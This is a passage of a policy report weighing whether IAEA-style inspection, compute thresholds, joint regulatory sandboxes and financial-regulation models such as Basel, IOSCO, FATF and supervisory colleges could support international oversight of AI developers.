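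Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge that chip production is concentrated, but they expect Chinese companies to catch up eventually and note that smugglers have taken large numbers of restricted chips into China. Brundage himself thinks inspectors could track the ten largest data centres but would struggle with the top hundred. Watching only the best-known companies would not be enough either, because the leading frontier developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI.

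Inspectors also learn little about what chips are for by counting them. A country can run a nuclear power plant without enriching uranium to weapons grade, so enrichment to that level is suspicious. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, found no such line for AI, because a system that helps chemists design medicines could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. AI also has no equivalent of the 8 kg of plutonium that might make one bomb. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, while AI becomes more useful by degrees.

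### A threshold that has to keep falling

Supporters of computing controls often propose a threshold, such as 10²⁶ arithmetical operations used to train a model. Inspectors would examine only the training runs above it. This would work only while dangerous capabilities require that much computing.

They require less every year, because developers find more efficient methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the scores of 179 models on 38 tests onto a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

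C = k ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is the number of operations used to train it, k measures how much extra computing helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. From three families of Llama models they estimated k at 0.168, and they found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The computing needed for a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of

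exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall just as fast to catch the same capability.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Threshold now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (lowest estimate) | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Sixfold (central estimate) | 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Fiftyfold (highest estimate) | 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²² |

The range is wide mainly because the three Llama families gave different values of k. The method also assumes that better algorithms help small and large training runs equally, which may be wrong. But a regulator cannot safely plan on the lowest estimate, which implies that methods have not improved at all.

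The central estimate means that inspectors would soon be looking for much smaller installations. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a rough figure for Nvidia's H100. A company would need about 29,000 such chips to finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. After a year of progress, it would need about 4,800 for the same capability, and after two years about 800, which fit into a hundred ordinary AI servers. Meanwhile, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Together, these trends mean that the chips sold in one quarter could support 15 times as many runs at the falling threshold as those sold a year earlier.

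Inspectors who examined only training runs above 10²⁶ operations would already miss many leading models. Anthropic used fewer operations than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, points out that this figure includes the later stages of training (backslashN, 2026). Kaplan adds that public estimates of the computing used have typically been too high, so an agency would need the company's own records to know whether a model exceeded the threshold.

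backslashN considers this bad news for most proposed agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. That is largely right for an agreement meant to keep a particular capability out of everyone's hands. A less ambitious agreement could still use a threshold to gain time. If the computing needed falls sixfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power reaches the leader's present level in about 15 months. Governments could use those months to prepare hospitals, banks and power companies, but only if they examined the leader's model in the first place.

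A better measure might help. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A company could not evade such a limit by training more efficiently, because a model that predicts text better has a lower loss, however few chips the company used. But Kaplan notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Inspectors would also have to get the figure from the company.

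Another suggestion is to account for all of a company's computing. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log all the hours their chips are used, by type of work. It concedes that its basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but argues that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the computing, a company with a million H100s could hide enough each year for seven training runs of 10²⁶ operations. The IAEA has the same difficulty at a large plutonium plant, so it also relies on seals and cameras.

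None of these limits covers what a model can do after training. In AISI's hacking exercise, no model succeeded until the testers let it process at least 30 million tokens (the word fragments that models take in and produce). A dangerous model can therefore look harmless when testers allow it too few tokens.

### A reason to let inspectors in

Countries accepted IAEA inspection partly because they wanted reactors, fuel and medical technology. Horowitz and Kahn call this arrangement an export cartel and doubt that AI suppliers could run one. Klyman and Piliero point out that many models just one generation behind the best are free to download. A government satisfied with those has little reason to admit inspectors to its data centres. Access to chips is a stronger inducement, but only while chip-making countries agree to withhold chips from those that refuse inspection.

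Brundage suggests a different benefit. If an agency audited everyone with very large amounts of computing power against the same minimum standards, each competitor would know that the others were taking basic precautions and would feel less pressure to abandon its own. This is a good reason for the US and China to admit inspectors. It matters much less to a country that has no frontier developer and so isn't competing.

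Companies also have to agree to testing, or governments have to compel them. Klyman and Piliero report that firms built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. According to Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, one of Stewart's main objections to the nuclear comparison is that private companies dominate AI.

Some companies now invite outsiders to assess them, as Anthropic has done with METR, but the company sets the terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, while Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers.

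Secrecy alone does not disqualify an inspection, since the IAEA also keeps states' declarations confidential. But IAEA inspectors have a legal right to check those declarations, and the agency's Board can act on what they find. METR can tell the public that it saw enough, but a foreign government cannot check that claim.

### Consequences for breaking the rules

Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, thinks an AI agency could usefully set standards, carry out inspections, share information and prepare for emergencies. He is more doubtful about enforcement. The IAEA depends on the Security Council and powerful states, as North Korea, Syria and Iran have shown, and Wasil finds the same weakness in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

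The OPCW has stronger formal powers than the IAEA. It can begin a "challenge inspection" of a member within 12 hours of giving notice. It suspended Syria's privileges in 2021 for breaking the chemical weapons treaty, but Russia, which supported Syria, blocked tougher measures in the Security Council. In 2024 the US accused Russian forces of using chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's governing body and the US imposed sanctions, but the OPCW opened no official investigation.

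A-Baki admitted that the Security Council's paralysis was a problem but did not commit to changing which countries hold a veto. Two of the countries with a veto, the US and China, are home to most of the companies an AI agency would need to inspect.

Brundage takes Iran as evidence that good inspectors are not enough. Few people doubted the IAEA's main findings about Iran's nuclear programme, but other countries still bombed Iran. He also identifies a "last mile" that inspectors cannot easily see. The US and Israel agreed that Iran was enriching uranium but disagreed about whether it had decided to build a weapon. An AI inspector might likewise confirm the size of a data centre without learning that the company had switched off a safety feature because it slowed research down.

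The other difficulty is that there may be little time to respond. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb, which left time to negotiate if Iran decided to build one. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system could take hours or even seconds, though nobody knows yet. A body that meets only a few times a year, like the IAEA's Board, could not act in time on a change made in an afternoon, even with clear evidence.

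Wasil replies that even a temporary, imperfect agreement could be worthwhile if most states complied long enough for researchers to learn how to control advanced systems. That standard is reasonable, and it suggests that an inspection agency has the best chance under a temporary agreement among the few countries with the largest data centres, above all the US and China. The case for a worldwide agency with IAEA-style inspectors is much weaker, because most countries have little to inspect and the threshold for deciding where to inspect would soon be out of date.

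### Twenty-four IAEA tools applied to AI

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) separately assesses 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme, whereas the debate usually treats the IAEA as a single model to adopt or reject. For each tool, the paper covers whether an AI version could exist, how hard it would be to build, who would have to cooperate and how soon it could work. Krawec takes no position on whether to found an agency.

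The IAEA combines what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and what the agency learns from other sources. Krawec discusses three of the agency's tools in detail.

| IAEA tool | Possible AI version | Krawec's rating | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources | Public collection of model releases, research papers, patents and chip shipments | High | Nobody, though someone must fund it |
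| Voluntary reporting scheme | Developers publish incidents, outside audits and results of attacks on their own models | Medium | Companies |
| Inventory of nuclear material | Confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre | Low | Governments, which would need a body able to demand it |

The IAEA's database collects news reports, journal articles, official publications and social media posts twice a day. Software tags each item by country and facility, and analysts then confirm or discard it. Krawec thinks an independent research group could build a similar database for AI without permission from any state or company.

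These ratings measure how easily someone could start using each tool, not how much it would reveal. A public database would be easy to start because it would contain only what companies had published or had not kept secret. Inspectors would learn far more from the hardware inventory, but it gets the lowest rating because no authority can demand it. Krawec recommends combining all three streams, as the IAEA does, so that each can expose errors in the others. Until somebody has the right to inspect, however, one of the three streams will depend on companies inviting inspectors in.

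### What changes when the participants volunteer

Several critics of an IAEA for AI prefer institutions that supervise products. Afina and Lewis suggest a staged release with audits and risk assessments, modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. Horowitz and Kahn name the same agency, along with ICAO and the International Telecommunication Union, which sets standards for communications. A joint sandbox is close to what these critics want, and it avoids much of the trouble with inspectors because nobody has to find the product. The company with the scan reader, for example, has asked two regulators to look at it.

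The company may still be tempted to cheat, since a good exit report could help it in both countries. It could leave failed cases out of the results, test one version and sell another, or keep quiet about an incident. The regulators therefore need to check what the company has declared, but they don't need to search the country for undeclared software.

A regulator can make a full list of software versions and test runs a condition of entry to the experiment. Krawec's low rating for inventories does not apply here, because it was based on the lack of such authority.

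Checking a software version is easier than measuring a quantity of plutonium. A computer can calculate a short fingerprint, called a hash, from any file, and changing a single character produces a different hash. If the hospital records the hash each time the software runs, both regulators can check whether it was the agreed version. This serves much the same purpose as an IAEA seal and has no measurement error. The check fails if the product sends its questions to a model on another company's servers, because the regulators cannot calculate the hash of a file they never receive.

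Test logs need a different check. Suppose the trial covers 1,000 scans and the company has falsified the results of 5% of them. If the regulators pick 60 scans at random and compare the company's results with the hospital's, the chance that they find at least one false result is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

If the company has falsified only 1%, the chance falls to about 45%. Regulators can accept this because ten false results in 1,000 usually change the overall score only slightly, whereas 8 kg of plutonium missing from 8,000 kg may be enough for a bomb. Regulators should draw the sample from the hospital's list of scans, not the company's log, because any cases the company left out will be missing from the log.

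| IAEA function | Equivalent in a joint sandbox | What reviewers inspect | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Minimum requirements for tests and records | Testing plans | Yes |
| Invited reviews of regulators | Outside experts examine the participating authorities | Staffing, case files, exit reports, responses to incidents | Yes |
| Technical assistance | Training, shared test software, statisticians on loan | Whether an authority can repeat a test by itself | Yes, if someone pays |
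| Emergency information | Prompt warnings to every participating authority | Incident records held by the hospital and the company | Yes |
| Declarations and accounts | A full list of versions and test runs | Model versions, test logs | Yes, in a simpler form |
| Seals and cameras | Hashes, and logs that reveal later changes | The version running in each hospital | Mostly, but not for models on another company's servers |
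| Site inspections | Visits agreed in the testing plan | A sample of test logs against hospital records | Yes, in a simpler form |
| Search for undeclared activity | None | Nothing | No |
| Report to the Security Council | Suspension or exclusion by the regulators | The evidence of a breach | No |

A sandbox can omit the search for undeclared activity only because its purpose is modest. If a frontier developer submitted a model to a joint sandbox, the regulators would learn about that model but nothing about a stronger one the company was still training. Governments worried about the stronger model need a different arrangement, and the objections to inspectors apply fully to it.

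### Standards, reviews and assistance

The IAEA's safety standards bind a state in any project the agency assists. A joint sandbox can similarly require participants to accept common standards for the test without changing their general law. The standards could cover record-keeping first, because regulators can agree on what a log must contain before they agree on what counts as a good score. For the scan reader, the log would record the software version, the settings, every result and any repeated runs. For an AI agent, it should also include the computing budget, since AISI found that a low limit on computing can make a capable model fail.

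Incident records need a common rule too, or one hospital will report only injuries while the other also reports near misses. Wasil thinks the IAEA's emergency centre, which spreads information quickly and lets countries ask for help, is worth copying. Klyman and Piliero cite another example, a Cold War agreement that required the American and Soviet navies to warn each other of dangerous manoeuvres. Two regulators could agree to tell each other within, say, two days about any missed tumour that might have affected treatment, and to give advance notice of every software update.

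Invited reviews might work better in a sandbox than they do in the nuclear industry. A government can ignore the IAEA's advice about its nuclear regulator and keep its power plants running. If reviewers found that one of the sandbox's regulators never checked test logs, the other regulator could refuse to rely on its results until it did. That would give the regulator a practical reason to improve without involving the Security Council.

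Most of the debate about an IAEA for AI leaves out technical assistance, and Krawec leaves the agency's aid programme for later research. Yet a joint sandbox depends on such assistance whenever one regulator has far fewer specialists than the other. A regulator that took part without running any tests, as Kenya apparently did in the AI institutes' joint exercises, could not repeat a sample of the scan reader's tests or judge whether the results held for its own patients. Teaching a regulator to test medical software carries little of the danger of nuclear aid, because the skills do not help anyone build a weapon. The countries that pay for it therefore do not need to demand intrusive inspections in return.

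## Holding regulators to common standards without a treaty: lessons from finance

The IAEA's inspectors can demand access because states have signed treaties granting it, but financial regulators have agreed on most of their common standards without a treaty. No international court can order a country to adopt these standards, so compliance depends on the risk of losing access to foreign markets, reputation among other regulators, or the confidence of investors.

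### Published grades for banking rules

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision consists of central banks and bank supervisors from 27 jurisdictions. It writes minimum standards, which each member is supposed to put into its own law. The best-known standards concern capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses.

Since 2012 the Basel Committee has checked whether its members' rules match its standards. Experts from other members compare the two, and the Committee publishes a report with one of four grades. In December 2025 it graded the UK's rules on stable funding "largely compliant", the second-highest grade, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025). By then it had assessed every member's rules on that subject.

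A poor grade carries no penalty, but investors and foreign supervisors can read it, and a bank from a country with weak rules may pay more to borrow or face tougher conditions abroad. The grading seems to lead to corrections. According to *Basel members make progress on regulatory alignment*, the Committee found 98 flaws in national rules and members had dealt with most of them, though some countries were slow to act.

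Large members can keep their rules despite a bad grade. In 2014 the Committee rated the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest grade, partly because they exempted some derivatives from a capital charge. The EU kept the exemption, and its banks continued to operate everywhere they had before.

### The late arrival of Basel III

The Committee's biggest failure concerns the last part of Basel III, its response to the financial crisis of 2008. These standards limit how far a bank can reduce its capital by using its own risk models. Suppose a bank has lent €100 billion. The standard formula counts this as €60 billion of risk, but the bank's model counts only €30 billion. If the bank needs capital worth 8% of its risk, its own model requires €2.4 billion. Under the new "output floor", the model's figure cannot fall below 72.5% of the standard one:

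€60 billion × 72.5% × 8% = €3.48 billion

Delaying the floor reduces the capital this bank must hold by more than €1 billion, so each government has a reason to let others apply it first.

The Committee moved the original deadline from January 2022 to January 2023 because of the pandemic, according to JD Supra's *Prudential regulation in 2026*. *Hong Kong, India, Turkey lag behind on Basel III framework* reported that only three countries had published final rules less than three months before the new date.

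| Jurisdiction | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Canada, Japan, Saudi Arabia | Published final rules before the 2023 deadline |
| EU | Most rules in force since January 2025; market risk rules postponed to January 2027 |
| UK | Most rules due in January 2027; banks may use existing market risk models until January 2028 |
| US | No final rules; Federal Reserve vote expected this month |
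| Russia | No update since September 2021 |

American regulators published a Basel capital proposal in 2023 and replaced it in March 2026 (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). The new version set no date for banks to comply (Bautzer and Wilkes, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, 2026). On 1 December, a senior Federal Reserve official told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year*, 2026).

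The American delay led the UK and the EU to delay their own rules. The UK waited to see what the US would do and is now two years behind its original date, according to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (2026). The EU put off its market risk rules to protect the "international level playing field", according to Mondaq's *Splintering of the international capital framework*.

Even so, the standards have been widely adopted, although nobody can enforce them. According to the Basel Committee, the output floor and the revised credit risk rules were in force in about 85% of member jurisdictions at the end of September 2026. The revised market risk rules were in force in just over 40%, and 47% of members had completed the whole package. Nearly all the rest have told their banks to comply by April 2027. But the US is home to eight of the roughly 30 banks that regulators consider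 most important to the global financial system, so a count of jurisdictions understates the gap in adoption.

Grading does little to prevent delay, because assessors cannot grade a rule that a country has not yet written. The Committee plans to publish its assessment of the US version of the final capital rules in 2029 and those of the last members in 2030, more than seven years after the deadline. AI regulators could easily delay in the same way. If the US postponed a common standard for frontier models, other governments would hesitate to impose it on their own developers.

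### Peer reviews by the Financial Stability Board

The G20 governments founded the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009 to coordinate the bodies that write financial standards. It brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions and consults about 70 more through regional groups, according to the FSB's *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026). The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) hosts its small secretariat.

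Members of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) agree to undergo peer review. Some reviews examine one country, and others examine how all members have handled one subject. Officials from other members collect answers to a questionnaire and draft a report. The members then discuss the draft, and the FSB publishes the final report. Publication makes these reviews harder to ignore than the confidential discussions under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, but the pressure is only reputational because the FSB cannot fine or exclude a member.

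The FSB and the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which represents securities regulators, recently tested the method on cryptocurrency. In October 2025 each completed a review of how countries had applied its recommendations (IOSCO 2025). The FSB found significant gaps and inconsistencies two years after issuing its recommendations. IOSCO checked 20 jurisdictions, 11 of them FSB members, against 10 of its 18 recommendations.

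Reviews of older standards have found better compliance. IOSCO examined how 55 jurisdictions monitor risks to the whole financial system and found a high level of compliance, with most of the weaknesses in emerging markets. The difference is probably due more to time than to peer review, since regulators have had many years to adopt the older standards. AI rules are closer in age to those for crypto, so early reviews are likely to find many gaps.

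### A memorandum that regulators have to qualify for

If the Belgian securities regulator suspects insider dealing through an account in Singapore, it needs the bank records and the name of the person behind the account, which only authorities in Singapore can demand. Since 2002, IOSCO's multilateral memorandum of understanding has set out how regulators help each other in such cases. The memorandum creates no legal obligation, according to IOSCO's *MMoU Frequently Asked Questions*.

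To sign it, a regulator must first answer nine questions about its powers and attach the relevant laws. It must show, for instance, that it can obtain bank records, identify who controls a company, and help a foreign regulator even if nobody has broken the law at home. One of seven verification teams, staffed by regulators that have already signed, checks the answers. A screening group then makes a recommendation, and the chairs of three IOSCO bodies decide.

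An applicant that falls short learns which power it lacks. It can then promise to seek that power and, if it agrees, be named on a public list of regulators that have made the same promise. A regulator can use this to persuade its own parliament to change the law. If a signatory later stops cooperating, the chairs can end its participation.

Regulators that don't sign the memorandum face disadvantages. In 2013 IOSCO decided to gradually restrict non-signatories' influence over its main decisions, according to CMS's *IOSCO* (2013). Some regulators also tie market access to cooperation. India requires foreign investors in its shares and mutual funds to live in a country that has signed the memorandum or a bilateral equivalent, as DerivSource reported.

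The memorandum had eight signatories in its first year and 129 after two decades, according to IOSCO. By February 2026 it had 131 (IOSCO, 2026), and Belize joined later in the year (Mondo Visione, 2026). Signatories exchanged information 526 times in 2006 and 6,359 times in 2024. These figures measure use rather than results, because an exchange counts whether or not it leads to a conviction. But regulators would probably not keep sending thousands of requests a year if they went unanswered.

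More demanding terms have attracted fewer regulators. In 2017 IOSCO added an enhanced version of its memorandum of understanding, under which regulators can also share telephone and internet records and compel people to attend interviews (SFC's *IOSCO EMMOU*). By the end of 2024 only 32 jurisdictions had applied, and IOSCO had set up a group to find out why the others had not.

This kind of screening would suit a joint sandbox. GFIN's regulators often discovered differences between their powers while a firm was already waiting for a testing plan. The scan reader's two regulators could each ask the other in advance whether it may inspect the hospital's logs, send them abroad and suspend a trial, and ask to see the law that grants each power. Personal data would need separate attention. Securities regulators had to add a special arrangement in 2019 for transferring it between European authorities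 and those elsewhere, and 63 authorities had signed by the end of 2024.

### Public lists of weak countries

FATF uses the harshest method of the four. After assessing a country's defences against money laundering, it can place the country on a public "grey list" until the government completes an agreed plan of reforms. FATF also keeps a shorter "black list", which has long included North Korea and Iran, and calls on other countries to take protective measures against those on it.

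Banks and investors may check a grey-listed country's payments more closely or take their business elsewhere, even though FATF does not ask anyone to stop trading with it. Estimates of the cost to the country vary widely. White & Case's *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing* cites studies in which payments into listed countries fell by up to 10% and inflows to their banks by about 16%. It also cites a fall in capital inflows of 7.6% of GDP, but that figure refers to quarterly GDP, according to The Shift News' *Malta's foreign capital inflow could drop* (2021), so the fall is equivalent to about 1.9% of annual GDP.

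For Malta, which FATF listed in 2021, a fall in flows of 7.6% of quarterly GDP would have been about €247 million. *Do Warnings Change Behavior* estimates a fall of only 1.3–2.6%, or about €42–85 million for Malta. It compares flows just before and after FATF announces a listing, which helps separate the effect of the listing from that of the problems that led to it.

*Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) found mostly negative correlations between listing and economic indicators from 2008 to 2015, but some positive ones later, possibly because FATF had changed how it compiled the list. The paper warns against treating every correlation as an effect of listing. Listing may also have little effect on a strong financial centre. The United Arab Emirates was on the list from 2022 to early 2024, yet it ranked second only to the US for new foreign investment projects in 2023, according to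 AGBI's *UAE grey list removal cements global finance hub status* (2024).

The United Arab Emirates still worked with FATF to get off its grey list, and Malta got off within a year. Governments apparently dislike being listed even when investment continues, so embarrassment may push them to comply as much as pressure from investors does.

### Supervisory colleges

A supervisory college is the closest parallel to joint oversight of one AI company. It is a standing group of regulators that supervise the same international bank in different countries. The home supervisor, from the country where the bank has its headquarters, chairs the meetings. Members share information about the bank, assess its risks together and plan for a crisis, but each keeps its own legal powers. In the EU, members must try to agree on how much capital the bank needs, and the European Banking Authority can settle some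 disputes.

Members of a supervisory college cooperate because they need each other. A host supervisor sees only the local branch and depends on the home supervisor for a view of the whole group. The home supervisor needs information from abroad and knows that a worried host can restrict the branch. College meetings are confidential, so outsiders cannot count the problems the colleges have solved.

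The Bank of Credit and Commerce International is a well-documented failure of cross-border supervision. It operated in some 70 countries and split itself between Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, so that no single supervisor saw all of it. Supervisors from several countries formed a college to oversee it in the late 1980s, but the fraud continued until they closed the bank in July 1991. The college's regular meetings did not help much because every member had partial and partly false accounts and none was responsible for the whole bank.

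A college for a frontier AI developer could compare incident reports and check that the company gave every regulator the same answers. In banking, the home supervisor chairs the college and normally has the most information and the strongest powers, but the chair of an AI college could know less than some of the other members and have less power to find out. Most frontier developers are based in the US, where federal testing is voluntary, while the EU's AI Office has legal powers but would sit in the college as a host regulator.

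The maker of the scan reader would be easier to supervise this way, because its home device regulator already has authority over it. Once the product went on sale, the two regulators could turn their joint sandbox into a small supervisory college and keep sharing reports of missed tumours.

### Building a prototype together

Financial authorities have also built technology together. In many countries, customers can tell their bank to share their financial data with another company, an arrangement called open finance. It rarely works across borders, because countries use different data formats and different ways of checking who is requesting the data. BIS's *Project Aperta* describes a prototype that links the national systems of Brazil, Hong Kong, India, the UAE and the UK.

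The BIS Innovation Hub, the bank's technology arm, led the work with the FCA and the central banks or monetary authorities of Brazil, Hong Kong and the UAE. The prototype connected to India's network, but no Indian authority appears among the partners. Commercial banks and technology firms helped test the prototype.

The team built a neutral layer that translates between existing systems, instead of asking countries to adopt a single one. The testers tried two tasks. In one, a small company opened a bank account abroad by sending verified records from its bank at home. In the other, the testers followed a trade deal from the contract and letter of credit through the shipping documents to the final payment.

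The prototype showed that the national systems can connect without changes to their core design. It also showed that the law is the larger obstacle, because countries would have to adjust their rules before anyone could use the link in practice. BIS's *Project Aperta* (2026) calls the project a "regulatory testbed" and suggests that a few countries with advanced systems try it first.

Aperta got further than most of GFIN's applicants, partly because a permanent institution supplied the staff and managed the work, and because the authorities chose the problem themselves instead of waiting for firms to apply. They also had an easier task, since no regulator had to admit a risky product to its market. A joint AI sandbox could start the same way, with shared test software such as Luxembourg's Configurator, and admit its first company once the software works.

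### A stability board for AI

In a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who now heads Microsoft's AI division, proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board modelled on the FSB. The board, supported by national regulators and standard-setters, would watch for dangers from AI that could spread between countries, coordinate the response, and make regulatory arbitrage harder.

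AI, like finance, falls under many separate authorities, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates such authorities without a treaty or a large staff. A similar board for AI could do most of what September's Call for Control proposed for a new institution, but not the verification, because, like the FSB, it would have no inspectors.

Financial authorities have become worried about AI. In August 2026 the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, urged regulators to prioritize the safe release of advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*. He warned that these models might exploit weaknesses in computer systems and spread disruption through finance. His request was to existing regulators, and he did not propose a new board.

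Whether the model would work outside finance depends on who the regulators are.

| What supports compliance in finance | Medical device regulators | Regulators of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Power to keep a foreign firm out | Yes, they can refuse the product | In the EU; few others have it |
| A detailed standard to compare rules with | For manufacturers' procedures, less so for AI tests | Hardly any |
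| Customers or investors who avoid weakly supervised firms | Hospitals could | Little sign of it |
| Established authorities with experienced staff | Yes | Mostly new, and few |

Exclusion from foreign markets matters most. An international bank needs branches and payment accounts abroad, and authorities there can take them away. After the fraud at the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, the US allowed the Federal Reserve to refuse or close a foreign bank's branch if the home country did not supervise the whole group properly. A bank can therefore lose its American business because its home supervisor is weak, much as Mexican airlines could not add American routes after the US downgraded Mexico's aviation safety rating.

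An AI developer doesn't need a branch in every country where people use its model. A government could block the service, but its own companies and researchers would lose access to some of the best models. A small country that did this would probably hurt itself more than the developer. The EU's market is large enough to make the threat of a block credible, and a group of smaller countries acting together might also be able to make a credible threat.

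Defenders of an AI stability board can fairly reply that finance did not start with these advantages. The Basel Committee was founded in 1974, agreed its first capital standard in 1988 and began grading its members only in 2012. The securities memorandum started with eight regulators. But AI regulators may not have decades, and the Basel Committee had a common measure, the capital ratio, long before it began grading. AI institutes that tested the same model got different mathematics scores and are still working on a common measure.

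Device regulators are in a much better position because they can refuse the scan reader. Public hospitals could also decline to buy products tested under a regulator that had failed a screening of its powers. That would give a weak regulator's own companies a reason to press for reform, as FATF's lists do for banks, without requiring a global board.

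## Choosing between a binding agreement and voluntary coordination

Bank supervisors have spread most of their standards without a treaty, but nuclear inspectors need one to do their work. Two regulators who plan to test the scan reader together have to decide which situation is closer to their own. They can decide this point by point, because the same agreement can be binding in some parts and voluntary in others.

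### What makes a promise binding

Scholars of international law usually separate three things that people group together as "binding". Obligation is the strength of the legal commitment. Precision is how exactly the text sets out what a state must do. Delegation is the power of a third party, such as a court or an inspectorate, to interpret or enforce the commitment. An agreement can be strong on one of these and weak on the others.

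Suppose the two regulators want to hear about missed tumours. A statement that they "intend to share information on incidents" is weak on obligation, precision and delegation. A treaty article that requires each of them to report any missed tumour within 48 hours has obligation and precision, but nobody can settle a disagreement about whether a case counts. Naming an arbitrator would add delegation. The same 48-hour rule in a memorandum of understanding would be just as precise but would have no legal force.

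| Arrangement | Obligation | Precision | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada–Norway statement on AI | None | Low | None |
| Basel capital standards | None | High | Assessors from other members, who publish grades |
| Securities regulators' memorandum | None | High | Three IOSCO chairs, who can end a regulator's participation |
| EU rules on AI sandboxes | Strong | Fairly high | The EU's Court of Justice |
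| IAEA safeguards | Strong | High | Inspectors and the Board of Governors |

The first row comes from the Government of Canada's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation*. Ministers from the two countries met at an AI summit in India in February 2026 and "committed to explore" working together on frontier models and computing capacity. Because they promised only to explore cooperation, it would be hard for either government to break the commitment.

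The securities regulators' memorandum has no more legal force than the ministers' statement, but its members use it heavily, partly because it sets out exactly what they can ask each other for. Regulators who cannot get a treaty can still insist that a voluntary agreement be this specific.

### The trade-offs

A memorandum can take effect on the day the regulators sign it. A treaty usually has to go through ratification, the step by which a state formally agrees to be bound. The British government must lay most treaties before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying them. In the US, a treaty in the constitutional sense needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, although presidents conclude many international agreements without it. But a parliament that has approved an agreement is more likely to fund it, and the agreement will be harder for a new minister to abandon.

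Treaties are also slow to revise, because amendments often need ratification too. This is a serious drawback in AI, where a computing threshold could be out of date within a year. Negotiators who want a treaty should therefore put numbers in a technical annex that regulators can change themselves.

Demanding terms, not just legal force, may put countries off joining an agreement. Far fewer securities regulators have applied for the enhanced memorandum than signed the original, although neither is legally binding. A voluntary scheme with terms as demanding as a treaty's might not attract many more members.

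A treaty makes a promise more credible because a government that breaks a treaty damages its reputation for keeping others. But the effect depends on the exit clause. If a country can leave on a few months' notice, its partners cannot rely on its commitment for much longer than that.

Regulators also need protection from legal challenge. If a joint committee rejects a company and a regulator simply applies that decision, the company could argue in court that the regulator never made the decision itself, as national law may require. A company could also sue a regulator that sent its trade secrets abroad without a legal power to do so. A memorandum cannot supply a missing power, and a treaty may not either. In Britain, a treaty does not change domestic law until Parliament legislates, while in the Netherlands some treaty provisions apply directly. Regulators should therefore check their own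 statutes before they negotiate the form of the agreement.

### Why high compliance can mislead

States keep most of their treaty commitments, even though hardly anyone punishes them for breaking one. In the early 1990s a group of scholars, including the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, concluded that enforcement matters little. They thought states usually fail to comply because the text is ambiguous, they lack the means, or circumstances change. The remedies would then be clearer rules, technical help and openness. Downs calls this group the managerial school in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*.

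*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) accepts that compliance with international agreements is high but disputes what this means. It gives the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the local orchestras. She attends concerts in her own district and in one that made no cuts, hears few mistakes in either, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearsed less may have switched to easier music. Similarly, states may comply with agreements because those agreements require them to change little.

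Governments rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break, so a high rate of compliance may show only that they promised little. Downs and colleagues therefore look at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

In one example, two countries each charge a 100% tariff. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more if it cheats while the other complies. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. The only deterrent is that the other country will raise its own tariff again for a time. Two periods of retaliation are enough to protect a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut larger than about 37%. The figures depend on invented preferences, but the pattern holds wherever the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of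 the agreement.

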